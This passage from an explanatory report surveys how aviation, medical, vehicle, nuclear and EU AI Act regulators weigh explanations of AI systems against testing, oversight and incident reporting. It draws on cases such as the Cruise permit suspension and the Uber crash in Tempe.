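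In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may need no formal qualification.

The concept paper separates two uses of explanation. One is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know why a system behaved as it did but have time to find out. The other is for pilots and air traffic controllers, and EASA treats it as part of human factors, alongside alarms and screen design. EASA also accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "black box" far enough, and lets them limit the remaining risk by other means, such as having another system supervise the AI. At the reactor, a good supervising system could partly make up for a poor explanation.

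EASA sorts AI systems into levels by the role people play. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system can act under their oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention at the time. The reactor's network would be at Level 3. EASA first released guidance for that level in June 2026, as a draft for comment.

None of this is yet a general legal requirement. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency had still not published its responses to comments in September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. However, EASA already applies the concept papers to some applicants' projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary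 rules do not cover.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent set of explainability objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, and recommends starting with low-risk applications. For now, applicants have to fit AI into the existing certification process. Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

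### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI under the same law as other devices. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The riskiest devices need a fuller application, usually with clinical trials. The FDA generally does not require an explanation of each output in either case. It looks at the intended use, the test results and the instructions for users.

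Explanation can, however, exempt software from review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption relies heavily on doctors to spot bad advice, but the experiments on human review suggest that explanations help them do this little or not at all.

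The FDA also has a way to deal with software that changes after approval. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining a sepsis detector on data from new hospitals.
- A protocol for making and testing them. It might allow a new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of cases and does no worse for any age group.
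- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without applying again. This is a reasonable compromise between freezing a model and letting the manufacturer change it at will. But the FDA approves the test and not each updated model, so a weak test could let through a series of bad updates.

### Medical AI in Britain

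The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found a weakness in the current system, in which many manufacturers place their own AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, so little is known about the risks and benefits to patients.

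The Commission wants regulators to monitor a device throughout its working life rather than rely on a single approval. Its most distinctive proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits until it proved safe enough for a fuller licence. The Commission also recommends a way to authorise changes in advance, fines for manufacturers who break the law, and a public source of safety information about each device, including adverse incidents.

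Staged authorisation should reveal common problems, such as a scan-reading model that fails on images from one hospital's machines, but it is less useful for rare ones. If a stroke detector handled 600 supervised cases without a dangerous error, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that its rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 200. Hospitals also need staff to supervise, and the chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called the health service's capacity to do this "the real test".

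The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify the devices.

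The public seems to want accuracy more than explanation. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 people, who made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition. Explainability was more prominent in responses to the Commission's call for evidence, and Patient Safety Learning lists it among the things respondents considered key to using AI. In MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government had already accepted that manufacturers should say how far the basis of a device's outputs is interpretable. A manufacturer could meet this request by admitting that its device is opaque.

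### Explanations in NHS safety files

In addition to device law, the National Health Service (NHS) has its own software safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what controls it. Neither defines what counts as evidence that an AI system is interpretable.

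Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes filling this gap without creating any new documents. Explanation evidence would enter the existing files at five points:

1. When engineers look for hazards, they use average SHAP scores to find features that the model should not depend on.
2. When they test the design, they compare explanations of single cases with clinical expectations.
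3. When clinicians evaluate it, they check that they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case summarises these findings and the risks that remain.
5. After release, staff watch for changes in the explanations.

Explanations are most useful in the initial search for hazards and in monitoring after release. A hazard search only has to find reasons for suspicion, and explanations are good at providing them. Monitoring how explanations change could also give early warning. If a sepsis model suddenly begins to rely on a different blood test, staff can investigate before they know which patients had sepsis.

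Checking single cases against clinical expectations is much weaker evidence, because a bad model can also produce a sensible list of factors. The proposal relies heavily on SHAP and LIME, and Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated sepsis system. Nobody has yet shown that adding this material to NHS safety files prevents harm.

### Road vehicles

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations wrote the first widely adopted binding rules on automated driving. Its 2020 regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires the car to record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

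A broader draft covers automated driving systems generally. The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed the text in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. It could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks, and a safety case for each automated driving system. Assessors would examine both and test the safety case's claims on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers would then have to monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems. They would not have to explain why a car made a particular manoeuvre.

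In countries that approve vehicles before sale, a government authority examines the evidence. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the federal regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Some states also require permits, so Waymo needs California's permission to carry passengers there but does not need federal safety approval for its driving software.

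### Nuclear power

The nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles on AI in September 2024. The principles are advisory, and existing nuclear safety standards still apply. The regulators want the amount of scrutiny to depend on how bad a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. They also recognise that an AI component's chance of failure is hard to quantify. Engineers should therefore design the rest of the plant so that such a failure does not lead to an accident.

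Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995, has a computerised system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Its designers added a second shutdown system that uses no software, partly because nobody could prove that the software in the first was reliable enough. The same reasoning applies to the chemical plant's monitor.

An operator of a British nuclear site submits a safety case to the regulator. In the United States, plant operators can make some changes without prior approval, but not changes that would more than minimally increase the chance that safety equipment malfunctions. An operator who cannot estimate how often a neural network fails will struggle to show that using it meets this condition. Explanation might help engineers understand the network, but the joint principles do not require it for approval.

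### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers all these industries to some extent, as well as many less dangerous uses. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, justifies the law partly by how hard it is to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act bans a few uses, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which range from AI in robot-assisted surgery to software that sorts job applications.

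The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, and make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The provider must also design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. This duty is to make oversight possible, so a company could meet it without showing that its reviewers catch errors. EASA writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

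Providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses outside regulated products. Where AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside inspection, the usual inspectors also check the AI. For aviation and road vehicles, lawmakers instead build the Act's requirements into each industry's own rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that part of the Act.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of the changes in June. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for separately listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reactor's network might count as a safety component of pressure equipment, in which case the later date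 would apply. Some other parts of the Act have started. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) describes rules that apply from 2 December 2026. A ban on AI "nudification" apps also took effect that month.

### The right to an explanation

The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from organisations whose decisions significantly affect them, covering the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Vredenburgh and Buijsman want, because it covers the decision and not just the network's calculation. The right depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

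The right to an explanation applies only to the separately listed uses, except critical infrastructure, and doesn't cover AI built into products such as medical devices. Someone living next to a gas network run with AI therefore can't ask for an explanation as someone refused a loan can. This is partly reasonable because a safety system on a gas network doesn't usually make decisions about particular people. But the people in most physical danger have to rely on the regulator to ask questions for them.

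European privacy law offers a second route. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, not just a copy of the formula. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. That would be a counterfactual explanation, so a company could still choose whichever one is hardest to challenge.

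### Frontier AI developers

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models that could cause "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties, including by fining developers or restricting a model.

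Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, examines who inside a company must answer for these risks. Under the code, a developer assigns four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. It must also give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. This resembles putting a named manager in charge of the reactor's network, but it separates the people who manage the risk more clearly from those who check them.

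California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also protect employees who raise concerns and publish a report when they release a new model.

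Neither place requires government approval before developers release a frontier model. The airliner and the medical device face a stricter procedure, although their intended uses are much narrower and easier to test. Frontier developers also do not have to explain individual outputs. They may cite interpretability research in their reports, as Anthropic does, but the law mainly requires them to describe their own safety procedures and follow them.

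### After approval

Approval rests on evidence about the past, so every regime needs a way to detect when that evidence no longer holds, starting with records. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. At the reactor, useful logs would include the sensor readings, the network's output, the software version and each time the monitor intervened.

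In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), the academic Eding Yi argues that aircraft should also record the alternatives an AI considered and every handover between machine and person. Sensor readings and commands are easy to record faithfully. A list of the reasons for a choice is much less certain to be faithful, because it may be another post hoc explanation.

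Companies must also report serious incidents, usually within these limits.

| Regime | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, manufacturers of medical devices | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, frontier developers | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

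The deadlines for high-risk systems in the EU will take effect when the postponed duties do. Most of these rules concern harm that has already happened, but European aviation law requires staff to report many dangerous events within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The reactor needs a similar rule for near misses.

One reason to have separate investigators is that a regulator may be reluctant to find fault with its own decision to approve a system. In England, an independent body investigates patient safety in the health service. Taylor (2026) reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* that this body has opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, which generates written notes from spoken consultations. Some of these products are not medical devices under current MHRA guidance, so the investigators can examine risks that no device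 regulator has reviewed.

The last step is withdrawing approval. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. State officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Withdrawal was fairly easy because San Francisco could manage without the taxis. It would be much harder for a regulator to order a chemical plant to switch off a network it can't run safely without, so the plant's operator should keep a tested alternative.

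### What investigators found in Tempe

With good records, investigators can reconstruct an accident in detail. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combined the car's data with video from inside and outside it to build a timeline accurate to fractions of a second. The NTSB investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate the industry.

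The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded an alarm and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The safety driver, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Phone records indicated that she had been streaming a television programme.

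Several of these failures came from decisions people made about the software around the learned model. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not predict Herzberg's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay was also a deliberate choice. An explanation of the classifier might have shown why it confused a person pushing a bicycle with a vehicle, but it would not have revealed any of these decisions.

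Other failures were outside the driving software. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, this braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and it did little to check whether the remaining driver was paying attention. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and Arizona had not required one.

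The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Yi points out that people can be formally responsible without having the time, information or means to control what a machine does. That only partly excuses the Tempe driver, since the investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly. Uber later removed the one-second delay, restored the second crew member and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

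A safety case like the one in the UN draft would have required Uber to document that it relied on the driver, and an assessor could have asked for evidence that drivers stayed alert. This might have prevented the accident, although Uber could also have written a poor safety case, as BAE Systems did for the Nimrod.

### How much weight each regime gives to explanation

| Regime | Main basis for approval or compliance | Role of explanation |
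|---|---|---|
| EU right to explanation | Applies after a decision | Mandatory for some decisions about individuals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, documentation and oversight | Users must be able to interpret outputs |
| EASA's draft rules and guidance | Learning assurance and safety assessment | One item of evidence, and an aid to crews |
| NHS safety standards | Hazard log and clinical safety case | Optional evidence, which Gigiu would make routine |
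| FDA device review | Comparison with existing devices, or clinical evidence | Mostly dispensable, but can exempt advisory software |
| UN draft on automated driving | Safety case, tests and monitoring | Dispensable for individual manoeuvres |
| Joint nuclear principles | Existing nuclear safety requirements | Helpful, but not a condition |
| Frontier rules in the EU and California | Developers' own safety frameworks | Dispensable for individual outputs |

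The clearest duties to explain concern decisions about a person's loan, job or benefits. A person who loses out can use the explanation to appeal, and a successful appeal can often undo the harm. Where a failure could kill people, regulators mostly ask for tests, backups and plans for handling failures. EASA is a partial exception because it also asks for explanations for crews and investigators. But applicants may be able to compensate for an opaque system with other safeguards.

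Regulators may have reached this position partly because they know that nobody can reliably explain large neural networks, so the pattern is not independent proof that explanation is unnecessary. It still shows the reactor's operator roughly what an inspector would want to see. The shift chemist's list of factors would be minor evidence compared with the test results, the monitor's design and the record of near misses.
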